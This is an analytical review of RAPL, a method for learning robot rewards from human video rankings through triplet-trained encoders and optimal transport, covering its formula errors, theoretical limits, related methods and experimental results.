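In their December 2024 paper, Tian and colleagues put a stray minus sign in front of the transport cost, which cancels the minus sign already in the probability formula. Distances of 0.2 and 0.9 would then give a probability of 0.33, and training would push the second-best video away from the best one. The 2023 paper describes the distance in words, without the extra sign. The sign belongs in the reward and may have come from there.

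The other slip appears in both papers. They describe the training objective as maximum likelihood, but they print a sum of probabilities:

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{(a,b,c)} P(a, b, c)$$

Maximum likelihood maximizes the product of the probabilities of independent answers, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. The printed objective sums the probabilities themselves, which can rank encoders differently. For example, suppose one encoder gives a person's answers on two triplets probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and another gives both answers 0.50. The probabilities sum to 1 for each encoder, so the printed objective scores them equally. Their products are 0.11 and 0.25, so the second encoder has the higher likelihood.

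The difference also affects how training treats mistakes. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes on the distances, measured by how fast the objective changes with the gap between them.

| Distance to second-best | Distance to worst | Probability | Push, summing logarithms | Push, summing probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
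| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

Training with log probabilities corrects the worst mistakes most strongly, whereas training with plain probabilities focuses on undecided triplets and barely corrects the ones the encoder has badly wrong. Plain probabilities would be sensible if many labels were mistaken. Sucholutsky and Griffiths define alignment by the number of triplets on which encoder and person agree, and the sum of probabilities is a smoothed version of that count. So the printed objective could work, but it isn't maximum likelihood.

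### Which part of the encoder learns, and from which videos

In simulation, Tian and colleagues start from ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network trained on ImageNet. They replace its last layer, which sorted images into categories, with a linear layer that outputs 32 numbers. They train only this new layer on the rankings.

ResNet-18 feeds 512 features into its last layer, so the new last layer has $512 \times 32 = 16{,}384$ weights. Training on the human rankings changes only these weights, while the network's other parameters, about 11 million, stay fixed. It can therefore recombine the features learned from ImageNet but can't create new ones. If those features contained no information about the gap between two objects, more rankings couldn't add it to the embedding. The network also averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer, so the new layer can use an object's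 position only to the extent that earlier layers have encoded it in the features.

The encoder is trained on 150 ranked triplets. The direct reward model in the same experiments uses the same triplets and also tunes only its last layer, so comparing the two methods mostly tests how each uses the rankings.

A program draws the triplets at random from videos whose ground-truth rewards are spread roughly evenly. If the rewards run from 0 to 1, the best of three videos has an average reward of 0.75, the second 0.5 and the worst 0.25. The anchor is often mediocre, and in one triplet out of eight all three videos come from the worse half, so the label trains the encoder to place two poor videos close together. In about one triplet out of seven, the second-best and the worst differ by less than 5% of the range. The program still ranks those two correctly because it uses the reward formula, but a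 person would be close to guessing.

Tian and colleagues chose the even spread to reduce bias, and say that future work should study how to design the set. Building such a set requires knowing the rewards in advance. That is easy in a simulator, but elsewhere the rewards are what the method is meant to learn. In their experiments on a real arm, the videos came from a policy that had learned to copy 100 human demonstrations of varied quality, and the user gave 20 rankings per task. With real videos, the mix depends on how the policy behaves. If it picked up a cup properly in one video out of five, just over half of all random triplets would contain no proper pick-up, and their anchors would be the least bad failures.

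### When the better video is not the more similar one

The user ranks videos by how good they are, and training uses that ranking to label which videos are alike. Tian and colleagues call this a "preference-based" notion of similarity.

The inference is valid if the distance between two videos depends only on the difference in their rewards and grows with it, because the best video is then always closer to the second-best than to the worst. A less restrictive condition is also enough. In another 2011 paper, *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak assume that a person ranks objects by their distance from a common reference point, which can be thought of as the person's ideal. If the anchor were that ideal, a better video would by definition be closer to it, no matter how many features affected the distance.

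RAPL's anchor is only the best of three videos, so its similarity labels can be wrong even when the user cares about a single feature. Suppose the user wants the robot to carry a cup 10 centimetres above the table, and three videos show it at 9, 11.2 and 8 centimetres. The user ranks them in that order because they miss the ideal by 1, 1.2 and 2 centimetres. RAPL then labels the video at 9 centimetres as closer to the one at 11.2 than to the one at 8, although the height differences are 2.2 centimetres and 1 centimetre. If the heights are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on the ideal, one label in six contradicts the actual heights. Using a near-ideal video as the anchor every time would avoid most of these contradictions. In the simulated experiments, Tian and colleagues have ten expert demonstrations that could be used as anchors, but they use them only later, to compute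 the reward.

An encoder can still satisfy the label by recording how far the height is from 10 centimetres instead of the height itself. This may be better for building a reward, but it means the encoder has learned how much the user minds an error rather than how the user sees the cup.

The same issue is more pronounced when two behaviours look different but are equally good. For example, a robot might be able to reach for a cup of water from the left or the right, and the user might have no preference. One video shows a clean grasp from the left, a second shows an equally clean grasp from the right, and a third shows a grasp from the left in which a finger dips into the water. The user ranks the third video last. If the user happens to rank the first video highest, the label places it closer to the second than to the third. Someone judging by appearance could easily say the opposite.

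Training on such labels teaches the encoder to ignore which side the gripper comes from. This seems right as long as the user doesn't care about the side. But if someone later puts a laptop to the left of the cup, the user will care, and an encoder that ignores the side can't support the new preference.

The pressure to drop distinctions grows with the number of rankings. Suppose two videos look different but are equally good, and a third is almost a copy of the first but very slightly worse. When the first video is the anchor, the label requires the second to be closer to it than the near-copy is. The near-copy's embedding is almost identical to the first video's, so the second video's embedding must be too. With enough videos of every kind, satisfying all the labels would give equally good videos the same embedding, and the encoder would retain little besides the reward, making it in effect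 a direct reward model. A sample of 150 triplets is far too small to force this, so the features inherited from ImageNet can keep many distinctions that more labels would eventually remove.

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask people directly which two of three behaviours are most alike, and they count two behaviours as different if even one feature that matters to the person differs. By that standard, a video in which the robot pushes the objects together but stops short is unlike one in which it delivers them separately, even if the user's total reward for both is the same. If similarity is instead inferred from value, these two videos are as alike as two videos can be. RAPL's labels therefore describe what one user values in one task. That is narrower than the person's representation in the formal problem, though it may be all that a reward for that task needs.

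### A test without optimal transport

Another group, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), tested the triplet idea under harder conditions in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*. They used robots of four shapes in Zakka and colleagues' sweeping task, where equally good behaviours often look different. They trained on videos of good and bad attempts by robots of three shapes, then tested the learned rewards on the fourth.

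They trained an encoder on triplets ranked by a program, much as RAPL does, but used straight-line distance instead of optimal transport. Training ran for 4,000 steps of 32 triplets each, or 128,000 draws. They trained a direct reward model on 5,000 pairwise comparisons. On 400 new videos from the fourth robot, the triplet encoder's reward ordered 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 85% for the direct reward model. The policy trained on the triplet encoder's reward also performed poorly.

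Mattson and colleagues call this surprising, given the results that Tian and colleagues reported, and suggest that the mixed data or the missing transport distance may explain it. The reward and the training formula are other possible causes. They used Zakka and colleagues' reward, the distance to a goal embedding, so an encoder trained to compare whole videos was used to score single frames. Their printed probability formula also compares the distance from best to second-best with the distance from second-best to worst. If their code follows it, training never directly pushed the worst video away from the best. The experiment shows that many correctly ranked triplets are not enough on their own to produce a good reward, but with so many differences at once, it can't show that RAPL's own training step fails.

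### What the labels leave undetermined

The triplets don't fully determine the embeddings, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rotating all the embeddings together or changing the length of any of them leaves every cosine distance the same. Jamieson and Nowak treat two embeddings as equivalent when they imply the same answer to every triplet question, and a reward built only from distances loses nothing by treating them this way.

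The number of answers is a more serious limit. Jamieson and Nowak prove that determining the arrangement of $n$ objects in $d$ dimensions, up to this equivalence, takes at least on the order of $dn \log n$ comparisons. For 100 objects in 32 dimensions, that is about 15,000. This figure is rough because the bound is a growth rate, but it is about a hundred times RAPL's 150. The bound holds even when each comparison is chosen using earlier answers. When comparisons are chosen at random, as RAPL's are, Jamieson and Nowak show that almost all possible comparisons are needed.

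RAPL's task is easier than theirs in one respect. Their objects can be placed anywhere, but RAPL places every frame of every video with a single linear layer, so a label about three videos also moves all the others. The bound therefore doesn't prove that 150 labels are too few for a useful reward. But it makes it very unlikely that they recover the person's representation in the sense of the formal problem, where the encoder has to agree with the person on every possible triplet. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) studies the case in which some answers are wrong. It treats predicting new answers and recovering the embedding as separate problems, and an encoder can do well at the first without having solved the second.

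As with a direct reward model, the encoder can fit the labels using an irrelevant feature that happens to separate the videos in the right way. It also can't learn from the rankings whether a feature matters if that feature never varies among the ranked videos. For example, if every ranked video shows a white cup, it can't learn whether to treat a red cup as different.

Distances among bad videos get the least supervision, because a bad video is the anchor only when the other two in its triplet are worse. This matters less for RAPL than for most uses of an embedding, because RAPL's reward depends on the distance from the robot's video to a preferred one, and triplets with a good anchor train those distances.

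## How the distance to preferred videos becomes a reward for a policy

The trained encoder gives a distance between whole videos. Reinforcement learning usually works better with a reward for each frame, because the algorithm can then separate the good moments of a long attempt from the bad ones. RAPL gets these rewards from the transport plan, which already divides the total distance among the frames.

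### Splitting the cost among the frames

Let $C$ be the table of ground costs between the robot's frames and the frames of a preferred video, and let $P$ be the transport plan between them. The reward for robot frame $i$ is

$$r_i = -\sum_j C_{ij} P_{ij}$$

Row $i$ of the plan lists where the frame's weight goes, so the reward is minus the cost of moving that weight. A frame that closely resembles its matches gets a reward near zero, which is the maximum. Adding up the rewards over the whole video gives minus the total transport cost:

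$$\sum_i r_i = -\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij}$$

In the earlier three-frame example, the robot's frames are at 0, 1 and 1, the preferred frames are at 0, 1 and 2, and the exact transport cost is 1/3. The transport plan determines how that cost is divided among the robot's three frames.

| Plan | Frame 1, at 0 | Frame 2, at 1 | Frame 3, at 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, frame 3 matched with 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
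| Exact, frame 2 matched with 2 | 0 | −0.333 | 0 | −0.333 |
| Regularised, $\varepsilon$ close to 0 | 0 | −0.167 | −0.167 | −0.333 |
| Regularised, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −0.186 | −0.198 | −0.198 | −0.581 |

The first plan puts the whole penalty on the last frame, where the robot should have moved on, while the second puts it on the middle frame, where the robot was on schedule. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the first frame gets almost the same penalty as the others even though it matches a preferred frame perfectly, so it is hard to tell from the rewards where the attempt went wrong.

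Tian and colleagues have the policy maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count slightly less. This sum is close to the negative of the transport cost, but not equal to it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 frames, a mismatch in the last frame counts 61% as much as the same mismatch in the first.

### The training loop

In simulation, Tian and colleagues train the policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with two main parts. The actor is the policy. The critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given situation. The algorithm also adds a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Training repeats these steps:

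1. Run the policy for one episode and record the video.
2. Pass every frame through the frozen encoder.
3. Compute the transport cost from this video to each of ten expert videos, and pick the expert video with the lowest cost.
4. Use the transport plan for that pair to compute a reward for each frame.
5. Store the situations, actions and rewards in a buffer of past experience.
6. Draw samples from the buffer, fit the critic to them, and shift the actor towards actions with higher estimated value.

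In these experiments, the policy's input is the simulator's true state, such as the positions of the objects, and only the reward is computed from camera images. Tian and colleagues chose this setup so that differences between trained policies would come from the rewards and not from how well each policy processed images. The simulations therefore test a visual reward but not a policy that acts on images.

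Picking the closest preferred video matters when there are several good ways to do a task. Suppose one preferred video passes through 0, 1 and 2, and an equally good one passes through 0, −1 and −2. If all six frames were pooled into one target, a perfect copy of the first video would have a transport cost of 1, the same as a robot that stays at 0. If each attempt is compared only with its closest preferred video, the copy has a transport cost of 0 and the motionless robot still has a cost of 1.

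Under this rule, the quality of every example matters, because a robot that copies a bad video in the set gets the highest possible reward. RAPL in this form also needs examples of the task done well, here the ten expert videos, in addition to the rankings, while a direct reward model needs only the rankings.

### Why the same frame can earn different rewards

A frame's reward isn't known until the episode ends, because the transport plan must spread the robot's frames over all the preferred frames, and so the best match for an early frame depends on what the robot does later. Another drawback is that the same frame can earn different rewards in different episodes. The table gives the reward for a frame at 1 in three episodes, with the preferred video at 0, 1 and 2 and very light smoothing.

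| Robot's episode | Reward for each frame at 1 |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −0.167 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −0.222 |

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. A critic given only those inputs can't distinguish these episodes, so it learns an average of their rewards. If the buffer held one copy of each episode, the average reward for a frame at 1 would be −0.167, even though one of the three episodes containing that frame is a perfect attempt.

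Papagiannis and Li (2020) warn in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* that this can make the total reward hard to maximise. Their method needs complete episodes, so they train with an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's episodes. Soft Actor-Critic reuses old episodes, which saves simulation time but mixes data from many stages of training. RAPL's frozen encoder avoids one problem with this reuse by keeping the ground costs fixed, so recomputing an old episode's rewards would give the same values.

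*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) makes the reward available immediately by using a greedy rule. Each time the agent reaches a new state, the rule sends that state's weight to the nearest expert states that still have room, and it removes expert states once they are full. The resulting plan can be worse than the optimal one, because an early state may fill an expert state that should have been left for a later one. In the paper's three-state illustration, the greedy plan has a transport cost of 7, compared with 5 for the optimal plan. On the paper's simulated robots, however, the greedy cost stayed close to the exact distance. The reward still depends on the agent's past, because earlier states determine which expert states have room left.

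The experiments also support keeping the transport problem's column constraint, which limits how much weight each expert state can accept. Without this limit, the agent could stay near a few easy expert states, and performance dropped significantly on three of the six simulated robots.

### Earlier transport rewards and their features

RAPL takes its reward formula from work on imitation learning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations without being given a reward. The earlier methods differ mainly in where they get the features that determine the ground cost.

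Dadashi and colleagues mostly worked with simulated robots whose joint positions and speeds were available as numbers. Their ground cost is the straight-line distance between state-action pairs, after dividing each quantity by its standard deviation in the expert's data. Without this rescaling, performance fell significantly on all but one of the robots they tested. For a door-opening task seen through a camera, they trained a cycle-consistency encoder on 25 human demonstrations, and the agent consistently learned to open the door. An encoder that tracks progress was enough for this task because the only goal was to open the door.

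Papagiannis and Li learn the features while training the policy. They alternate between updating a network to increase the transport distance between agent and expert and updating the policy to reduce it. The network therefore emphasises whatever currently distinguishes the agent from the expert, whether or not people care about it. When they replaced the learned features with a fixed cosine cost on the raw states and actions, the agents received far less of the true reward.

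The robot systems closest to RAPL come from a group at New York University. *Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) applies the same per-frame formula, with cosine costs and entropy regularisation, to camera images. Its system, ROT, first trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, then takes the features from that policy's encoder. The encoder keeps learning along with the policy, so ROT computes rewards with a slowly updated copy of it to stop them from shifting too quickly.

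ROT also needs the copied actions during reinforcement learning. Haldar and colleagues found that starting from the copied policy and training on transport rewards alone made the robot lose what it had learned, because the new critic's first estimates were poor. They added a penalty for departing from the expert's actions. Its weight is the share of sampled situations in which the critic scores the original copied action higher than the current policy's choice, so the penalty fades as the policy improves. With one demonstration and an hour of practice per task, the robot averaged about 90% success across 14 tasks. It did much worse on a few, including one where the camera couldn't easily show whether a peg was inside a box or behind it. Haldar and colleagues suggest that the cause was this missing visual information, which a transport plan can't supply.

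A follow-up system, *Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023), learns corrections to an imperfect base policy from about a minute of demonstrations. Stable features were again important in its tests. Tian and colleagues point out that a transport reward in those experiments had almost no success on manipulation tasks when its encoder was trained by masked reconstruction.

Luo and colleagues applied the idea to recorded episodes that have no rewards, according to a survey by Zhu and colleagues. Their method uses optimal transport to compare each episode with an expert demonstration, and the transport plan gives a reward for every step. A standard algorithm then learns a policy from the labelled episodes without further practice. The method passes the rewards through an exponential function scaled by the episode's length, because each frame in a long episode carries only a small share of the weight and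 would otherwise get a tiny reward.

| Method | Source of the features | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Dadashi and colleagues | Rescaled states and actions, or a cycle-consistency encoder for images | Practice, with a reward at every step |
| Papagiannis and Li | A network trained to separate agent from expert | Practice, using only fresh episodes |
| Haldar and colleagues | An encoder trained to predict the expert's actions | Practice, starting from a copied policy |
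| Luo and colleagues | Raw states, in the basic version | Recorded episodes only |
| Tian and colleagues | An encoder trained on human rankings | Practice, using old and new episodes |

RAPL trains its encoder on videos and rankings, without recorded actions, and keeps it fixed while the policy learns. It changed how the features are trained but kept the existing reward formula. Tian and colleagues also credit Haldar and colleagues with the rule for choosing the closest demonstration. Any advantage of RAPL over earlier transport rewards should therefore come from the encoder, which can be tested by swapping encoders and keeping everything else the same.

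### Using the reward without a simulator

Reinforcement learning may need thousands of attempts, which is impractical for many tasks on a physical robot. Simulators are a poor substitute when objects bend or crumple, as a bag of chips does. For their hardware experiments, Tian and colleagues therefore replaced the training loop with these steps:

1. Train a starting policy on the 100 human demonstrations, and record videos of it from many different starting scenes.
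2. Train the encoder on the user's 20 rankings of these videos.
3. Use the resulting reward to produce 200 more rankings automatically.
4. Tune the starting policy on the 200 synthetic rankings.

Each synthetic ranking compares two action sequences that the policy generated from the same starting observation. The sequence with the higher total reward counts as preferred. Since the total reward is the negative of the transport cost, this is the sequence whose video is closer to a preferred video. The ranking depends only on the total, so ambiguity in the per-frame rewards doesn't affect it.

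The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models. It starts from a common goal in preference learning, to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (here, the starting policy). For an observation $o$ and an action sequence $a$, the goal is

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}\big[r(o,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

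where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best policy for this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, e^{r(o,a)/\beta}$$

It makes high-reward actions more likely than they were under the reference policy, and $Z(o)$ scales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(o,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)} + \beta \log Z(o)$$

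In practice $Z(o)$ is too hard to compute, because it sums over every possible action sequence. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(o)$ cancels when both sequences start from the same observation. Putting the difference into that formula gives a loss that contains no separate reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a^+ \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid o)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a^- \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid o)}\right)\right]$$

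Here $a^+$ is the preferred sequence, $a^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred sequence and halves the probability of the other, then with $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the label a probability of 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

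The version that Tian and colleagues print appears to contain two errors. It maximises the negative log of the label's probability, which would train the policy towards the rejected behaviour. It also divides the new policy's probability of the preferred sequence by the reference policy's probability of the rejected one, so the fraction is no longer a probability. With a coefficient of 1, it would equal 2 at the start of training if the preferred sequence were four times as likely as the rejected one.

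Tian and colleagues' robot uses a diffusion policy, which generates motions by removing noise from random numbers in many small steps. Such a policy can easily produce action sequences, but the loss needs the probability of a given sequence, which is hard to calculate. They therefore need an approximation, but they don't explain which one they used.

Synthetic rankings reduce the number of human judgements needed, but not the robot time, because somebody still has to record the behaviours. They also add no information about the user's wishes beyond the 20 human rankings and the preferred videos, so if the encoder doesn't capture how the robot holds a cup, many of the 200 labels will contain the same error. And since the compared behaviours all come from the starting policy, tuning mostly makes some of its existing behaviours more common. If the policy never picked up the cup by the handle,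 no ranking could show that the user would prefer that. The method therefore needs demonstrations that cover several ways of doing the task.

### What matching the features guarantees

Tian and colleagues justify the reward with an argument from inverse reinforcement learning that a robot that matches an expert's features also earns as much reward as the expert. Abbeel and Ng made this argument for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and optimal transport supports a broader version.

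Suppose the user's reward for a frame depends only on its embedding, through some function $g$. Suppose also that $g$ changes by at most $L$ when the embedding moves by one unit of distance $d$. With robot frames $x_i$ and preferred frames $y_j$, the row and column constraints let the difference between the two videos' average rewards be written as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g(y_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(x_i) = \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\big(g(y_j) - g(x_i)\big) \le L \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j)$$

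So the robot's average reward falls short of the preferred video's by at most $L$ times the transport cost. This bound holds even if $g$ is unknown, and it holds for any plan that satisfies the constraints, including the smoothed plans that RAPL uses and the greedy plans of Dadashi and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues give a stronger statement, Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, for exact transport with a true distance as the ground cost. In that case, the transport cost equals the largest difference in average value that any function with $L = 1$ can have between the two sets of frames, so no smaller bound holds for every such function.

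In the pushing task, the guarantee has $L = 1$ if the encoder keeps exactly the two quantities in the user's reward (the lagging object's distance from the goal and the gap between the objects) and the ground cost is the sum of their absolute differences. The preferred video has distances of 10, 5 and 0 and a constant gap of 1, so its average reward is −6.

| Robot's behaviour | User's average reward | Shortfall | Transport cost, both features | Transport cost, distance only |
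|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes together, stops halfway | −7.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Pushes one at a time | −10.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1.67 |
| Pushes together, closes the gap | −5.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

When the encoder keeps both features, the transport cost equals the shortfall in the first two rows. If it leaves out the gap, pushing one at a time has no higher a transport cost than stopping halfway, although the user dislikes pushing one at a time far more. The guarantee then no longer applies, because the user's reward depends on a feature missing from the embedding.

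In the third row, the robot does better than the preferred video. It closes the gap entirely after the first frame, which the user likes, but the transport reward penalises it for differing from the video. The guarantee limits how much worse than the preferred video a closely matching robot can do, but a robot that matches poorly may do better than the video. Training a policy on this reward therefore doesn't encourage it to improve on the preferred videos.

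In Papagiannis and Li's test with fixed features, an agent ended up close to the expert but performed poorly. They trained agents from two demonstrations on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Measured with the fixed cosine cost, the agent trained with that cost ended up 0.036 from the expert, compared with 0.073 for the agent trained with learned features. But the first agent earned a true reward of only 265, while the second earned 3,377. In most of their other settings, the agents with fixed costs were both farther from the expert and less successful, so the distance was somewhat informative but not a reliable way to detect failure.

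RAPL's use of cosine distance also weakens the bound. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance, so the shortfall is at most $L\sqrt{2 \times \text{cost}}$. Halving this bound requires cutting the transport cost to a quarter.

The larger difficulty is that $L$ is unknown and may not exist. In another of Tian and colleagues' simulated tasks, the user wants the robot to keep an object away from a forbidden area, and the ground-truth reward drops by 2 as soon as the object comes too close. Frames on either side of that boundary can look almost identical. Unless the encoder places them far apart, a video can incur the full penalty and still have a tiny transport cost. The encoder can learn to separate such frames from human rankings only if some ranked videos cross the boundary.

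## What the experiments found in simulation and on real robots

RAPL was tested on four simulated tasks, where a program ranked the videos, and three tasks on a real robot arm, where a person ranked them. In simulation, policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about as often as policies trained on the ground-truth reward. On the simulated arm, policies trained on the other learned rewards in the main comparison succeeded in about 10% of attempts or fewer. RAPL also did best on the real arm, but by smaller margins and with only 15 trials per task.

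### The simulated tasks and the program that ranked the videos

Tian and colleagues set two of the tasks in X-Magical, the flat, simplified environment of Zakka and colleagues' sweeping task. In the avoiding task, a robot pushes an object to a goal region, and the user wants both of them to stay out of a forbidden area on the way. The ground-truth reward is

$$r^* = -d_{\text{goal}} - 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[d_{\text{zone}} < d_{\text{safe}}]$$

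Here $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from the goal, $d_{\text{zone}}$ is its distance from the forbidden area, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the smallest distance from that area the user accepts. The last factor is 1 when the object is too close and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the robot's position, so the robot can drive through the area without penalty as long as the object stays far enough away. The second X-Magical task is grouping, in which the user wants two objects pushed to the goal together.

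The other two tasks use a Franka robot arm in IsaacGym, a more realistic physics simulator. One repeats the grouping task on a tabletop, with the same reward formula. The clutter task has two rectangular blocks and four cubes, some of them the same blue as the goal region. The user wants the rectangular blocks pushed to the goal together and doesn't care about colour:

$$r^* = -\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert - 0.1 \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lVert q_i - q_i^0 \rVert$$

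The first two terms are the grouping reward for the rectangular blocks. The third penalises moving any cube from its starting position $q_i^0$ to a new position $q_i$. Moving one cube 10 centimetres lowers the reward as much as moving the blocks 1 centimetre further apart. The arm also has to grasp one block and push the other with it, because a block slides unpredictably when the gripper's fingers push it directly.

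The program ranked each task's 150 triplets by their ground-truth rewards, so its labels contain no mistakes. An attempt counts as a success if the robot completes the task with a high ground-truth reward, but Tian and colleagues don't give the threshold.

The experiments compared RAPL with the ground-truth reward, a direct reward model trained on the same 150 triplets, and several encoders trained without rankings.

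| Encoder | What it learned from | Reward built on it |
|---|---|---|
| TCC | 500 demonstrations of the task, matched by progress | Distance to a goal image in X-Magical, optimal transport on the arm |
| MVP | First-person videos, by filling in masked parts of frames | Optimal transport |
| Fine-tuned MVP | The same, then images from the task | Optimal transport |
| R3M | First-person videos, using their time order and text descriptions | Optimal transport |
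| ImageNet | Labelled photographs | Optimal transport |

### Success rates with the simulated labels

| Task | RAPL's success rate | Other learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding, X-Magical | about 80% | lower |
| Grouping, X-Magical | about 60% | lower |
| Grouping, Franka arm | about 70% | about 10% or less |
| Clutter, Franka arm | about 65% | about 10% or less |

In all four tasks, policies trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about as often as those trained with the ground-truth reward. Policies trained with the ground-truth reward also failed in 20 to 40% of attempts, so many of RAPL's failures probably come from the reinforcement learning rather than the reward.

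The X-Magical figures are averages over five training runs. There RAPL also learned faster than the ground-truth reward. In the avoiding task, it took 10 epochs (fixed-length blocks of training) to reach 70% success, compared with 100 for the ground truth. In grouping, it took 100 epochs to reach 40%, compared with 150. (Both papers print "avoid" for the second comparison as well, but the two sets of numbers can't describe the same task.)

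A robot can learn faster from RAPL's reward than from the true one because the ground-truth formula scores only the current situation, whereas RAPL's reward also draws on ten expert videos that show a route around the forbidden area. Mattson and colleagues saw a similar effect in X-Magical, where Zakka and colleagues' progress reward, trained on successful videos, produced better policies than the ground-truth reward. The ground-truth reward in their task counted only the blocks already in the goal region, so it gave no guidance on getting them there. Fast learning therefore suggests that a reward guides the robot well, but not necessarily that it describes the user's wishes more accurately.

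As expected, the progress reward wrongly rose in both X-Magical tasks during videos in which the robot moved towards the goal while violating the user's preference. The direct reward model was much closer to RAPL on these simple scenes, with small errors on the disliked videos. Tian and colleagues call it a competitive baseline there.

The policy trained on the direct reward model performed very poorly on the robot arm, which surprised Tian and colleagues. To find out why, they compared the policy's true success rate with its score under that reward model. After 350 epochs the policy was earning a high learned reward, but its true success rate was still near zero. Reinforcement learning had found behaviour that the model scored highly but the user would have rejected, so the fault lay in the learned reward and not in the reinforcement learning.

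### Rank correlation with the ground-truth reward

Success rates depend on both the quality of a reward and the difficulty of training a policy on it. To compare the rewards more directly, Tian and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between the learned and ground-truth rewards for each of 100 videos. The correlation is 1 if the two rewards put a video's frames in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives the averages. In the last column, the program's training rankings came from videos of a Franka arm, but the test videos showed a Kuka arm.

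| Reward | Franka, grouping | Franka, clutter | Kuka, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Direct reward model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned MVP with transport | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| MVP with transport | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet with transport | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M with transport | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The ImageNet row is the most informative comparison because RAPL starts from the same network and uses the same kind of transport reward. The main difference is RAPL's new last layer, trained on 150 rankings, which raised the correlation on the grouping task from −0.09 to 0.59.

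This correlation is an odd measure of reward quality, though. Under exact transport, a perfect copy of a preferred video earns zero reward at every frame, which is the highest reward possible. The ground-truth reward rises during that video as the objects approach the goal, so the two rewards don't correlate. In the example videos, RAPL's reward does rise during preferred behaviour, but Tian and colleagues don't explain why. It may rise because the objects sit still in the goal region at the end of every good video, so the late frames match more closely than the earlier ones.

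A reward that only counted frames would do very well by comparison, because its correlation with the ground truth would be 1 on every video in which the true reward rises steadily. Its overall correlation would depend on the share of disliked videos among the 100, which the papers don't report. The cycle-consistency encoder, which comes closest to counting frames, is missing from the table.

The correlations also predict policy success poorly. The direct reward model had a correlation of 0.38 on Franka grouping, but its policy's success rate was about 10% or less. RAPL had a correlation of 0.47 on the Kuka arm, and its policy's success rate was close to that of the ground-truth reward. This may be partly because the 100 videos were fixed in advance, whereas training pushes a policy toward whatever behaviour the reward overvalues, including behaviour that appears in none of the videos.

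Mattson and colleagues found the same problem when they ranked whole videos instead of frames. They used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation between −1 and 1, to measure agreement with the true order. Two of their rewards scored 0.61. A third, for which they sorted the training videos into groups of similar quality and applied cycle-consistency within each group, scored only 0.52 but produced far better policies. They suggest that an average can be high even when the reward is wrong in a small but critical set of situations.

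### What the attention maps show

Tian and colleagues also wanted to see which parts of the image each network relied on. Their method relies on the way ResNet-18 averages its features over a coarse grid of image positions before the last layer. Averaging and applying a linear layer can be done in either order. Let $F_p$ be the features at position $p$, $W$ the last layer's weights and $N$ the number of positions. The embedding is then

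$$\phi(o) = W^\top\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p F_p\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p W^\top F_p$$

Each position contributes its own vector, $W^\top F_p$, to the embedding. The attention map shows the average of that vector's entries, with bright colours for high values.

RAPL's encoder showed high attention on the objects, the point of contact and the goal region, and lower attention on the arm. The direct reward model trained on 150 rankings showed high attention on parts of the arm and the background. With 300 rankings, its attention shifted slightly towards the objects but stayed high on the arm. This fits the explanation that the direct reward model had learned features that happened to correlate with good behaviour in the training videos.

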